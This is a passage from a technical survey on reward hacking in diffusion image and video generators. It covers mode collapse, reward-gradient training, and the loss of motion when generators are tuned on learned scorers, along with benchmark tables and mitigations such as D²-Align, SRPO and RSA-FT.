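| 7B, before training | 0.4340 | 0.5470 | 0.5528 | 0.4685 |
| 7B, HPS | 0.4160 | 0.4745 | 0.6530 | 0.4514 |
| 7B, HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.4255 | 0.6605 | 0.5815 | 0.4881 |
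| 7B, HPS + Grounding DINO | 0.4780 | 0.5697 | 0.6755 | 0.5161 |
| 7B, all three | 0.4775 | 0.6470 | 0.5880 | 0.5225 |

HPS training improved the small model on every measure, including realism, even though its images had saturated colours and malformed objects. The large model improved only in aesthetic quality, and its overall score fell from 0.4685 to 0.4514. One likely reason is that the small model began with many obvious failures, which training on even a flawed scorer can reduce. The large model had fewer, so more of its possible reward gains came from exploiting the scorer's errors.

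Adding ArtifactReward raised the overall WISE score in all ten comparisons, which covered both model sizes with each of the four rewards and with T2I-R1, an existing mixture of four scorers. Most of the gain was in realism. Aesthetic quality fell by 0.05 to 0.09 in every setting that included HPS. Hong and colleagues expected this drop because the new images were less saturated. It may mean that GPT-4o also scores images with strong colours somewhat higher.

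In the table, adding Grounding DINO to HPS raised the 7B model's overall score more than adding ArtifactReward did, and adding ArtifactReward to that pair raised it by only another 0.006. On a second benchmark, LLM4LLM, adding ArtifactReward to the pair barely changed the total. The gains from ArtifactReward were large on EvalAlign, which measures how faithfully images depict reality. For example, the score of the 7B model trained on HPS rose from 0.85 to 1.07. All three benchmarks use language or vision-language models as judges, and these could share some of ArtifactReward's blind spots.

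### Loss of variety

A generator can also end up producing nearly the same picture again and again. Each picture may be good, so a scorer that looks at one image at a time cannot detect the problem. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, explain why such scorers cause it. They divide the images for a prompt into $K$ modes, such as different compositions or styles, where mode $k$ has share $w_k$ and mean score $\bar r_k$. In an idealized model of training, the shares change as

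$$\frac{dw_k}{dt}=w_k\Big(\bar r_k-\sum_j w_j\,\bar r_j\Big)$$

The previous section's growth condition for weak optimization therefore applies at every moment of training, and eventually only the highest-scoring mode remains, however small its lead.

Suppose two styles each start with half of the images, and every image in one style scores 0.30 while every image in the other scores 0.29. The ratio between their shares then grows as $e^{0.01t}$, so by $t=300$ the first style makes up 95% of the images. This matches the optimal-policy formula, with $t$ in place of $1/\beta$. A KL penalty therefore limits this ratio, but without one it grows until the second style is gone. GRPO's division by the spread of scores can speed up this growth.

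Optimizing for a perfect scorer would also eliminate the second style if people really did like the first slightly more. A reward for single images has no term for variety, an omission similar to the one in the file-size reward. Whether the result counts as reward hacking depends on whether the true objective includes variety. It may not for someone who wants one good picture, but a designer looking for ideas needs several different ones.

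Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the problem more to the scorer. They call it preference mode collapse and treat it as a form of reward hacking. In one example, the prompt asked for minimalism and the generator produced an oily, overworked image, yet HPS-v2.1, an updated HPSv2, scored it highly. Adding "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score. A scorer with this bias rewards the same glossy look even when the prompt asks for something else, so the generator's images become less varied, both across prompts and for a single prompt.

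### Measuring variety with DivGenBench

Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, DivGenBench, with 3,200 prompts that explicitly ask for different things. It has 800 prompts for each of four properties, with a separate measure for each:

- For faces, the prompts vary age, ethnicity, gender and features. A face-recognition network turns each generated face into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine similarity between faces. Lower is more varied.
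- For artistic style, the prompts name 27 styles. The measure finds the most similar real painting for each generated image and estimates how much of a large collection of paintings the generator would eventually match. It divides this by the same estimate for a set of real paintings.
- For layout, the prompts ask for two to five of some object. A detector locates the objects, and the measure is 1 minus the average overlap between their positions in different images for the same prompt.
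- For tone, the prompts ask for particular levels of saturation, contrast and brightness. The measure adds up the standard deviations of these three quantities across images.

They applied it to FLUX.1-dev, a flow model, before and after training on HPS-v2.1. Two of the training methods were Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, both of which adapt GRPO to image generators. The table also includes their own method, D²-Align.

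| Generator | HPS-v2.1 score | Face similarity (lower is more varied) | Style | Layout | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| D²-Align | 0.343 | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 |
| DanceGRPO with D²-Align's correction | 0.319 | 0.278 | 0.205 | 0.604 | 0.437 |

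DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, the two methods with the highest HPS scores, also had the least variety on all four measures. Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of FLUX's style coverage and more than half of its tonal variation. Both methods also got worse at following prompts about objects, scoring 0.522 (DanceGRPO) and 0.517 (Flow-GRPO) on GenEval, compared with 0.663 for FLUX. When Chen and colleagues added a CLIP score to the reward, Flow-GRPO's style coverage recovered to 0.133 and its tonal variation to 0.316, both still below FLUX.

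People also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators compared sets of images from five generators and picked the set that best showed the requested variety. For tone, they chose Flow-GRPO 7.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and untrained FLUX 26.7%.

### Correcting the scorer's direction

D²-Align, short for directional decoupling alignment, generalizes the trick of adding "realistic" to the prompt. HPS-v2.1 scores an image by the cosine similarity between its vector and the prompt's vector $e$. D²-Align learns a vector $b$ that shifts the prompt's vector in a useful direction. It first forms $e_+$ and $e_-$ by adding $b$ to $e$ and subtracting it, rescaling each result to length 1. The corrected prompt vector is then

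$$\tilde e=e_-+\omega\,(e_+-e_-)$$

With $\omega=1.5$, this goes past $e_+$ by half the distance between $e_-$ and $e_+$. The corrected reward is the similarity between the image's vector and $\tilde e$.

Training has two stages. First, $b$ is trained for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected reward of the generator's images, with the generator frozen. Then $b$ is frozen and the generator is trained on the corrected reward for 20 steps. Chen and colleagues interpret $b$ as removing the scorer's bias. Another possible interpretation is that the corrected reward favours images like those the generator made before this training, somewhat as a KL penalty would, because $b$ was fitted to those images.

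D²-Align's images were more varied than untrained FLUX's on all four measures, and evaluators preferred them overall in 48.2% of comparisons among five generators. But its generator trained for only 20 steps, compared with 300 for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, and reached a lower HPS score than either. The methods update the generator differently, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but weaker optimization could explain some of D²-Align's advantage in variety.

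In a fairer test, shown in the last row of the table, Chen and colleagues added the learned correction to DanceGRPO and kept its other settings. Every measure of variety improved, and GenEval rose from 0.522 to 0.641, but the HPS score dropped to 0.319, just above FLUX's 0.310. An ordinary DanceGRPO run stopped at the same HPS score might also have kept much of its variety. But it would be less likely to exceed FLUX in style, layout and tone, as the corrected run did, so the correction probably does more than weaken the optimization.

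### Rewarding rare images

DiverseGRPO adds a bonus for variety, which the original reward lacks. For each prompt, it groups similar-looking images into clusters using DreamSim, a network trained to match human judgments of similarity. If a prompt has $N$ images, each image in a cluster of $n_k$ gets a base bonus multiplied by $\sqrt{N/n_k}$. If 15 of 16 images look alike, each of them gets 1.03 times the base bonus, and the remaining image gets 4 times. In one run, a side view of an elephant appeared at step 720 among more typical views, and the bonus helped the generator keep producing it.

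The second change is to apply the penalty for leaving the original model (the KL penalty) only in the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues made images share their first denoising steps and varied the number of shared steps. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the loss of variety. Flow-GRPO divides its KL penalty by the amount of noise added at each step. That noise is largest early on, so the penalty is weakest when the main differences between images are being settled. DiverseGRPO removes the division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps.

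With PickScore as the reward, DiverseGRPO raised the average DreamSim distance between images from 0.128 to 0.152 on the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and from 0.138 to 0.158 on FLUX. With HPSv3 as the reward on Stable Diffusion, the distance rose from 0.163 to 0.185. These are gains of 14% to 19%, and quality scores were also slightly higher than the baseline's. DiverseGRPO's penalty helped on its own, and adding its bonus helped further.

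The size of the improvement is hard to judge for two reasons. The baseline was Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty, which the researchers left out because it slowed the gains in quality, so the comparison doesn't show how much better DiverseGRPO is than an ordinary KL penalty. The headline result is also measured with DreamSim, which is part of the reward and so not a held-out metric. Other measures do support the improvement. For example, on Stable Diffusion with PickScore, the FID (a standard measure of distance between sets of images) between the trained and original generators' images fell from 56 to 43.

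A bonus for rare images also depends on the quality scorer to penalize bad ones. An image with a duplicated limb may look different enough from the rest to form its own cluster and earn the bonus, and its PickScore would then have to fall by more than the bonus adds.

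## Training through the scorer's gradient

Most of the training in the previous section used only the score of each finished image, which does not show which pixels raised or lowered it. Most scorers are neural networks, so a developer can also compute the reward gradient, the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel. For a 512 by 512 pixel colour image, the gradient contains 786,432 numbers, while the score is a single number.

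To train on it, the generator first turns noise into an image $x_0$, and the scorer rates the image. Automatic differentiation then computes how a small change to each pixel would change the score, and passes these derivatives back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c)=\left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\top}\nabla_{x_0}\, r(x_0,c)$$

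The last factor gives the pixel changes that would raise the score, and the first gives the effect of each parameter on the pixels. The update moves the parameters a small distance in the direction of the product. Many generators denoise a compressed version of the image, called a latent, so the derivatives also pass through the decoder that turns the latent into pixels. (The next section covers gradients in latent space.)

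### How far back the gradient goes

A diffusion model uses the same parameters at every denoising step, typically about 50 times per image. Three methods from 2023 differ mainly in how many of those steps they backpropagate through.

ReFL, which Xu and colleagues published together with ImageReward, stops denoising at a randomly chosen late step, has the network predict the clean image directly from there, and scores the prediction. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which completes the image and can pass the reward's gradient back through all 50 denoising steps. To save memory, DRaFT recomputes intermediate results instead of storing them, and it trains only LoRA adapters, small sets of weights added to the frozen network.

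Backpropagating through fewer denoising steps raised the score more. Stable Diffusion averaged 0.270 on HPSv2 before training. Training through all 50 steps raised this to 0.303, through the last ten to 0.343, and through only the last one to 0.347. Clark and colleagues found that the gradients grew very large when they passed through many steps, which probably made the 50-step version harder to train. Their best variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image several times and combines the last-step gradients. It reached 0.354.

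Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, had a worse problem when they trained through the full chain. Within two epochs, their generator produced the same image for every prompt. Their method, AlignProp, avoids this by randomly choosing how many steps to backpropagate through, from 0 to 50, for each update. In their tests, this scored higher than always using one step or always using ten, so the two groups disagree about whether short chains are best.

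All three methods are attractive because they are fast. On the same hardware, AlignProp took 48 minutes to reach an HPSv2 score that took Black and colleagues' policy-gradient method about 23 hours.

### The likeness to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often too small to see, that greatly alters a network's output. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) treats reward hacking under these methods as a form of adversarial attack. A small change $\delta$ to an image shifts the score by about $\nabla_x r\cdot\delta$. The change of length $\rho$ that raises the score most is therefore $\rho\,\nabla_x r/\|\nabla_x r\|$, which uses the same pixel gradient as the training above.

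Such changes can be tiny because an image has so many pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each of the 786,432 derivatives is 0.0001 in size. Moving every value by 0.001 in the favourable direction would raise the score by about 0.08, roughly DRaFT-LV's entire gain on HPSv2. That change to each value is about a quarter of the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record.

An attacker, however, edits one image and keeps the edit small. Reward-gradient training changes the generator's weights, so a texture that raises the score can spread to images for every prompt and build up from batch to batch, like the oversaturation described earlier. Nothing limits the total change to $\rho$, so the texture can grow until it is easy to see. Clark and colleagues saw this kind of spread when they trained a generator on only 45 animal names and the style it learned carried over to other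 subjects.

They also used the method to deliberately attack ResNet-50, an image classifier. The prompts asked for a bear, a dog or a mouse, and the reward was high when ResNet-50 labelled the picture a cat. The generator mostly kept the animals' shapes but gave them cat-like textures. Earlier research had found that such classifiers rely heavily on texture, and the training exploited that weakness in a way that was visible in the pictures.

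### Fine noise and repeated images

Generators trained this way often produce too much detail. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) shows images from ReFL and DRaFT covered in intricate detail and high-frequency noise. Clark and colleagues' generator produced detailed pictures even when prompted for a simple drawing.

These methods mostly train the late denoising steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues switched off the trained adapters for ten steps at a time and confirmed that the late steps settle the fine detail. But training only the last step does not limit the damage to that step, because the changed weights act at every step. With DRaFT-1, which trains only the last step, Clark and colleagues found that the images changed substantially only when the adapters were used for at least the last 10 to 20 steps.

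The other common symptom is a collapse to nearly identical images. When Clark and colleagues trained on the LAION aesthetic predictor, the images improved at first and then converged on one high-scoring picture. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the predictor's units during training (dropout) did not prevent this. A bonus for differences between images in a batch increased variety, but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the images overly stylized.

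Clark and colleagues reduced overoptimization by multiplying the adapter weights by a constant below 1 after training on HPSv2. This moves the generator part of the way back to its original state. It worked better than a KL penalty or early stopping, as measured by PickScore.

### Are policy gradients more robust?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that ReFL and DRaFT are more prone to reward hacking because both methods use the scorer's gradient directly. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with five methods and 1.5 million prompts, and had people compare the results.

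| Method | Uses the scorer's gradient | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | Human preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.170 | 5.783 | – |
| Policy gradient | No | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | No | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | Yes | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | Yes | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | No | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

ReFL had by far the highest ImageReward score, but people ranked it only fourth, which is consistent with reward hacking. It may also simply have optimized the scorer further than the other methods did. People preferred the policy gradient to DRaFT, which is a fairer comparison because their scores are almost equal.

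Zhang and colleagues trained their policy-gradient method with an extra loss that kept the generator good at denoising ordinary images, but ran DRaFT without it. When they removed the loss from their own method, the images became grainy and less realistic, so the loss may explain much of the method's advantage over DRaFT. RAFT, which trains a generator on its own highest-scoring images and never uses the scorer's gradient, diverged and came last.

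Other comparisons favor training through the gradient. In Prabhudesai and colleagues' study, people preferred AlignProp's image quality to that of Black and colleagues' policy-gradient method in 82.4% of comparisons. This is also weak evidence, because the policy-gradient method had raised the HPSv2 score much less and may not have trained long enough to improve the images.

In *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2025) provide a comparison at nearly equal scores. They trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 and had annotators rate images for 500 prompts. The last three columns give the percentage of ratings that were "excellent".

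| Method | HPS-v2.1 | GenEval (prompt following) | Realism | Aesthetics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX before training | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| ReFL | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5% | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3% | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO (policy gradient) | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3% | 8.5% | 3.7% |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO all raised the score, but none improved the overall human rating. DanceGRPO was no more robust than the other two. Its images were the least realistic and often too glossy, with bright outlines around objects, and its prompt following declined the most. It also used 480 GPU-hours, compared with 16 for ReFL and 24 for DRaFT-LV.

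These results, along with the malformed objects and written numbers that policy gradients produced in the previous section, make the claim doubtful as a general rule. The scorer's gradient clearly speeds up optimization, so training reaches the harmful stage sooner. It may also produce fine pixel patterns that random sampling rarely would. But a policy gradient can exploit any bias that makes sampled images score differently.

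### Taking gradients from a flattened scorer

Kim and Sim's remedy is based on the idea that a scorer is least reliable where its score changes sharply with small changes to the image. They replace the score with the lowest score in a small neighbourhood:

$$\tilde r(x,c)=\min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta,c)\;\approx\; r(x,c)-\rho\,\|\nabla_x r(x,c)\|$$

The approximation, which holds for small $\rho$, shows the effect. An image on a narrow peak loses much of its score, while one on a broad plateau loses little. The method, RSA-FT, does not retrain the scorer. It estimates the worst nearby image with a single step against the gradient:

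$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|}$$

It also looks for a nearby setting of the generator's parameters that would lower the score:

$$\epsilon=-\rho_w\,\frac{\nabla_\theta r}{\|\nabla_\theta r\|}$$

RSA-FT then generates the image again with parameters $\theta+\epsilon$, adds $\delta$ to it, and uses the gradient of that image's score to update $\theta$. An improvement in score that depends on exact pixel values or weights should mostly disappear under these changes. Kim and Sim set both $\rho$ and $\rho_w$ to 0.01.

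When Stable Diffusion 1.5 was trained on HPSv2, the sharpness of the score during training had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But both sharpness and image quality may change as training proceeds, so these correlations do not show that one causes the other.

The next table shows the results of adding RSA-FT to existing methods, again with HPSv2 as the reward. Before training, the generator scored 23.57 on HPS-v2.1 (here multiplied by 100) and 20.55 on PickScore.

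| Method | HPS-v2.1, original | HPS-v2.1, with RSA-FT | PickScore, original | PickScore, with RSA-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |

AlignProp alone shows mild hacking, since its HPS score rose while its PickScore fell below the starting value. RSA-FT reversed that fall but also raised the HPS score by seven points, so part of its benefit there may come from easier optimization rather than resistance to hacking. The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, a newer generator, where ReFL lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.37 and RSA-FT brought it to 22.41.

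PickScore and ImageReward are also learned scorers, so they may share some of HPSv2's errors. Kim and Sim also ran a human study, but they regard it only as supporting evidence because it had 17 participants.

### Subtracting a shared bias

Shen and colleagues address biases that do not depend on the prompt. They report that HPSv2 favours reddish images, PickScore purple ones and ImageReward overexposed ones. Their method, SRPO (semantic relative preference optimization), scores the same image twice, with a desirable phrase added to the prompt and then with an undesirable one. For a scorer based on CLIP, the reward is

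$$r_{\text{SRPO}}(x)=f(x)^{\top}(C_1-C_2)$$

where $f(x)$ is the image's vector and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the vectors of the two texts. Suppose an image scores 0.30 with "realistic" in the text and 0.27 with the undesirable phrase. If a red tint raises both scores by 0.02, the difference is still 0.03, and training has no reason to add the tint. The subtraction cannot remove a bias that is tied to one of the phrases, such as a scorer associating realism itself with red. A weighted version of the reward has the same form as the corrected prompt vector in D²-Align, which learns its direction instead of taking it from chosen words.

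SRPO also changes which denoising steps receive the gradient. ReFL's one-step prediction is poor at early steps, when the image is mostly noise. Shen and colleagues instead start from a finished image and add recorded noise. The network removes a small part of the noise, and a formula removes the rest exactly. This technique, Direct-Align, gives a clear image to score even at early steps. They also compared training on the earliest quarter of noise levels, the last quarter and the whole range. Training only on the last quarter produced far more images that annotators judged oversaturated, too smooth or short of detail.

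Early-step training was not enough by itself. With the ordinary HPS reward, Direct-Align's realism was rated "excellent" 5.9% of the time, less often than untrained FLUX's. With the subtracted reward, that rate was 38.9%, and the share of "excellent" overall ratings was 29.4%, compared with 5.3% for FLUX. The HPS score stayed at 0.289 after training with the subtracted reward, so a developer who chose among these models by HPS would have rejected the one people liked best.

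The comparison somewhat favours SRPO, the only method trained explicitly for realism. However, adding realism words to FLUX's prompts did not close the gap. SRPO did not improve prompt following (0.665 on GenEval, against 0.678 for FLUX), presumably because most of the prompt's content also cancels in the subtraction. The control words must also appear often enough in the scorer's training data. "Cyberpunk" was rare in HPSv2's data, and training towards it left grid-like artifacts.

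### Estimating a soft Q-function

SQDF, from Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, combines the reward gradient with a KL penalty at every denoising step. A Q-function gives the expected value of taking an action in a given state. The action is again the cleaner image $x_{t-1}$, and its value under the KL-penalized objective is

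$$Q(x_t,x_{t-1})=\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r(x_0)/\alpha}\mid x_{t-1}\right]$$

The average is over all finished images the original generator could still produce from $x_{t-1}$, and $\alpha$ has the same role as $\beta$ in the earlier formulas. The function is "soft" because it counts every possible image but gives more weight to high-scoring ones.

Computing this average would require finishing each image many times. SQDF instead predicts a single clean image $\hat x_0$ from $x_{t-1}$ and uses its score. For each step, training minimizes

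$$-\gamma^{\,t-1}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big)+\alpha\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_t)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_t)\big)$$

The gradient passes through one denoising step and the predictor instead of the full denoising chain, which would be unstable. The predictor is a consistency model, a network trained to produce a clean image directly from any noise level. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, reduces the influence of early steps, where predictions are least reliable. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, the first of 50 steps would have about 0.6% of the weight of the last. SQDF also stores earlier images and trains on them again to preserve variety.

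This estimate does not correct the scorer's errors, so the protection comes from the penalty and the discount. In one test, Kang and colleagues gave each method a limited number of queries to the aesthetic predictor. SQDF reached an aesthetic score of 7.87 with an ImageReward of 1.14. SEIKO, an earlier method that also combines reward gradients with a KL penalty, reached 7.80, but its ImageReward was −1.69. A policy gradient with a KL penalty scored poorly on both, with 6.63 and −1.35. SQDF's images were also more varied than those from either of the other methods.

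Without the discount, SQDF eventually reached a higher aesthetic score, but prompt matching and variety dropped sharply. Removing the stored images had little effect, lowering one measure of variety from 0.58 to 0.56.

SQDF reduces the weight of early steps, whereas SRPO trains them and reduces the weight of late ones. The choice of scorer may explain part of this difference. Kang and colleagues tested SQDF's discount with the aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, so strong training of the early steps, which settle an image's content, could easily replace the requested subject. Shen and colleagues mainly used scorers that take the prompt as input, and the hacking they measured was mostly in colour and texture, which the late steps control.

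## Video generators that lose motion or leave the scorer's training data

Reinforcement learning on video often produces clips with very little motion. The usual measure is dynamic degree, the percentage of test videos that the VBench benchmark classifies as moving rather than still.

### Why a still video scores well

Many developers score a video by running an image scorer on its frames and averaging the results. If three frames score 0.26, 0.28 and 0.30, the video gets 0.28, while a clip that repeats the third frame gets 0.30. Freezing the video on its best frame raises the average whenever the frames' scores differ. Motion tends to make them differ because moving objects blur and generators often distort moving limbs and faces.

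*NoisEasier* (2026) reports that videos drift towards static content even when the generator's weights are not updated. The method adjusts a video's starting noise to raise its scores, including HPSv2 and ImageReward averaged over frames, and it needs a separate motion reward to counteract the drift.

Scorers that evaluate the whole clip can have the same bias. Some measure consistency between neighbouring frames, which is perfect when the frames are identical. Others are trained on human choices and, according to *DenseDPO* (2025), learn the labellers' tendency to choose a slow clip without visible errors over a lively one with some. In the paper's test of VisionReward, a scorer for images and videos, copies made by repeating a single frame scored considerably higher than the original videos.

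In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) removed motion from edited videos in controlled steps. They made three altered copies of each video, one that held each displayed frame for two frames, one that held it for four, and one that repeated the first frame throughout. The next table gives the mean scores and how often an altered copy ranked first. VideoReward, which many researchers call VideoAlign after the project that released it, is a scorer trained on human preferences, with separate outputs for visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt.

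| Measure | Original | Held for 2 | Held for 4 | Frozen | Altered copy ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warping error between frames (lower is better) | 33.20 | 23.39 | 16.08 | 0.03 | 100% |
| Frame-to-frame consistency | 0.869 | 0.919 | 0.950 | 1.000 | 100% |
| VideoReward, overall | −1.54 | −1.38 | −1.43 | −1.51 | 76% |
| VideoReward, motion quality | −0.65 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.13 | 98% |
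| VideoReward, match with prompt | −0.17 | −0.49 | −0.51 | −0.76 | 22% |

A random ranking would put an altered copy first 75% of the time, because three of the four candidates are altered. VideoReward's overall score is therefore about as good as chance, while its motion-quality score is systematically wrong. One likely reason is that labellers judge motion quality mostly by the absence of visible errors.

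By contrast, 25 human raters casting 500 votes preferred the original to the two-frame hold 96% of the time and to the four-frame hold 98% of the time. This is consistent with the labellers' bias towards slow clips, because holding frames makes a video stutter without removing its visual errors, whereas a slow clip can look cleaner.

### Training on these scorers

Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, measured how much motion a generator loses when it trains on such scores. Their method uses the flow model's ordinary training task, which is to predict the velocity, or direction, between a clean video and noise. They take a generated video $x_0$, mix it with noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t=(1-t)x_0+t\epsilon$, and minimize

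$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,r\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-(\epsilon-x_0)\|^2+\beta\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t)-v_{\text{anc}}(x_t,t)\|^2\right]$$

Here $r$ is the video's reward relative to those of other videos for the same prompt. A positive $r$ pulls the network's prediction $v_\theta$ towards the direction that leads to this video, and a negative $r$ pushes it away. The second term keeps the prediction near that of an anchor, such as the original model. The default video runs set $\beta$ to zero, which removes this term, so nothing held the generator near its starting point.

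They trained Wan2.1, an open video generator with 1.3 billion parameters, on three combinations of rewards. Guidance is a technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, and the figures before training are for sampling without it.

| Reward | VBench overall | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.02 | 54.17 |
| VideoAlign's three scores | 71.04 | 2.78 |
| VideoAlign, with HPSv3 in place of visual quality | 80.39 | 5.56 |
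| The same plus an optical-flow reward | 84.13 | 75.00 |

Two of the 72 videos moved (a dynamic degree of 2.78), even though the reward included VideoAlign's motion-quality score. With HPSv3, VBench's overall score rose above its starting value while almost all the videos stayed still, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the loss of motion.

The optical-flow reward measures motion directly. RAFT, a network that estimates how far each pixel's content moves from one frame to the next, examines eight pairs of neighbouring frames. For pair $k$, $m_k$ is the average movement of the fastest 5% of pixels, and the reward is

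$$R=\frac18\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\right),\qquad \tau=\frac{6\min(H,W)}{256}$$

where $H$ and $W$ are the height and width in pixels. At 480 by 832 pixels, $\tau$ is 11.25 pixels per frame, and faster movement earns nothing extra. Because only the fastest pixels count, a small moving subject is enough.

This reward clearly restored motion, but dynamic degree is a poor test of how well, because VBench computes it from RAFT's optical flow, which the reward also uses. The reward doesn't check whether movement makes sense, and a shaking camera could earn it. For a second generator, Choi and colleagues changed the formula to subtract the median movement in the frame, which discounts camera motion, and to reduce the reward for very fast movement. The gain in overall quality is also smaller than the table suggests, because the untrained generator scores 83.10 when sampled with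 guidance.

Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraftOOD*, had less success with optical flow. They trained the same generator on HPSv3 with three optimization methods.

| Method | HPSv3 | VideoAlign motion quality | Dynamic degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.70 | −0.34 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO | 5.11 | −0.43 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 0.21 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR | 8.10 | 0.47 | 4.86 |

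Methods that raised HPSv3 more also removed more motion. VideoAlign's motion-quality score was highest for the generator whose videos moved least. Adding a RAFT reward to HPSv3 slowed the loss of motion but did not stop it. The two studies used different reward mixtures and training methods. The weight on the motion reward probably matters, since that reward has to outweigh any gain in the other scores from stillness.

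For about one prompt in six, Fu and colleagues instead added four videos from outside sources to the generator's own samples and trained the generator to reproduce the outside videos. Dynamic degree recovered to 44.41, slightly below its starting value, and the HPSv3 score ended at 7.32. They had selected the outside videos partly by HPSv3 score, so these videos may carry some of HPSv3's bias against motion.

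Results for video editing are more mixed. Li, Gao and colleagues trained two editors through the scorer's gradient. A reward combining appearance and consistency measures cut motion by 61% on the first editor but raised it by 19% on the second. A baseline reward that used RAFT cut motion by 35% and 88%, respectively. Their own scorer left motion almost unchanged on the first editor and raised it by 9% on the second. It takes the differences between neighbouring frames as an extra input, and it learned to rank original videos above both copies with frames held still and copies with random jitter, so that movement alone would not earn a high score.

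### Scoring only the last frame

A developer can also reduce the pressure towards stillness by scoring fewer frames. In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used ImageReward's gradient to train a generator that produces a video from the first frames to the last. Scoring only the last frame gave a degree of motion more than 10 percentage points higher than scoring randomly chosen frames.

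They attribute the loss to ImageReward, which rates each frame's texture and match with the prompt but not movement. When random frames are scored, every part of the video has to look like a high-scoring picture. When only the last frame is scored, earlier frames can differ from it without lowering the score. This change stops discouraging motion but doesn't reward it, since a still video could score just as well. The generator had also already learned motion in an earlier training stage, so the reward stage only had to preserve it.

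### A scorer that reads latents

All these scorers need finished frames. Decoding latents into frames for every training sample takes a lot of compute, so some developers train a latent reward model, which scores the noisy latents directly. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that generators exploit such scorers very quickly, which they call latent reward hacking.

Their scorer uses the first eight blocks of the generator itself, again the 1.3-billion-parameter Wan2.1. A small network called the head combines the features from the eighth block into one score. They trained the head on pairs of better and worse videos from a preference dataset, then froze it and trained the generator to raise the score.

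Without any restraint, the score levelled off near 0.95 after about 20 updates. The videos began to blur by step 15, showed grid-like artifacts by step 24 and had collapsed by step 100. In a second run, Su and colleagues added the generator's ordinary training loss on the dataset's videos as an anchor, and video quality declined much more slowly.

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency | Score of dataset videos | Score of generated videos |
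|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 | 0.551 | 0.666 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 | 0.554 | 0.753 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 | 0.540 | 0.781 |

These numbers come from the table that reports the anchored run at each checkpoint. The ablation table gives different values for a fixed scorer at step 500: 67.06 for dynamic degree and 60.01 for imaging quality. Imaging quality had fallen by then in both tables, but motion had fallen in only one. Subject consistency rose as a by-product of stillness, since a subject that does not move looks the same in every frame.

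The generated videos also moved away from the scorer's training data. In another fixed-scorer run, Su and colleagues compared the features that the scorer's head receives for dataset videos and generated videos. Only 1.3% of the videos' nearest neighbours came from the other group, and the generated videos lay beyond the high-scoring end of the dataset's range. Ackermann and colleagues showed the same distribution shift with points in a square. But the scorer already rated generated videos above the dataset's before training began, so some of its error predated training.

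Su and colleagues give three reasons for the speed:

- Latents are continuous, so a tiny change to one channel can move the score. A language model can change its output only by swapping whole tokens.
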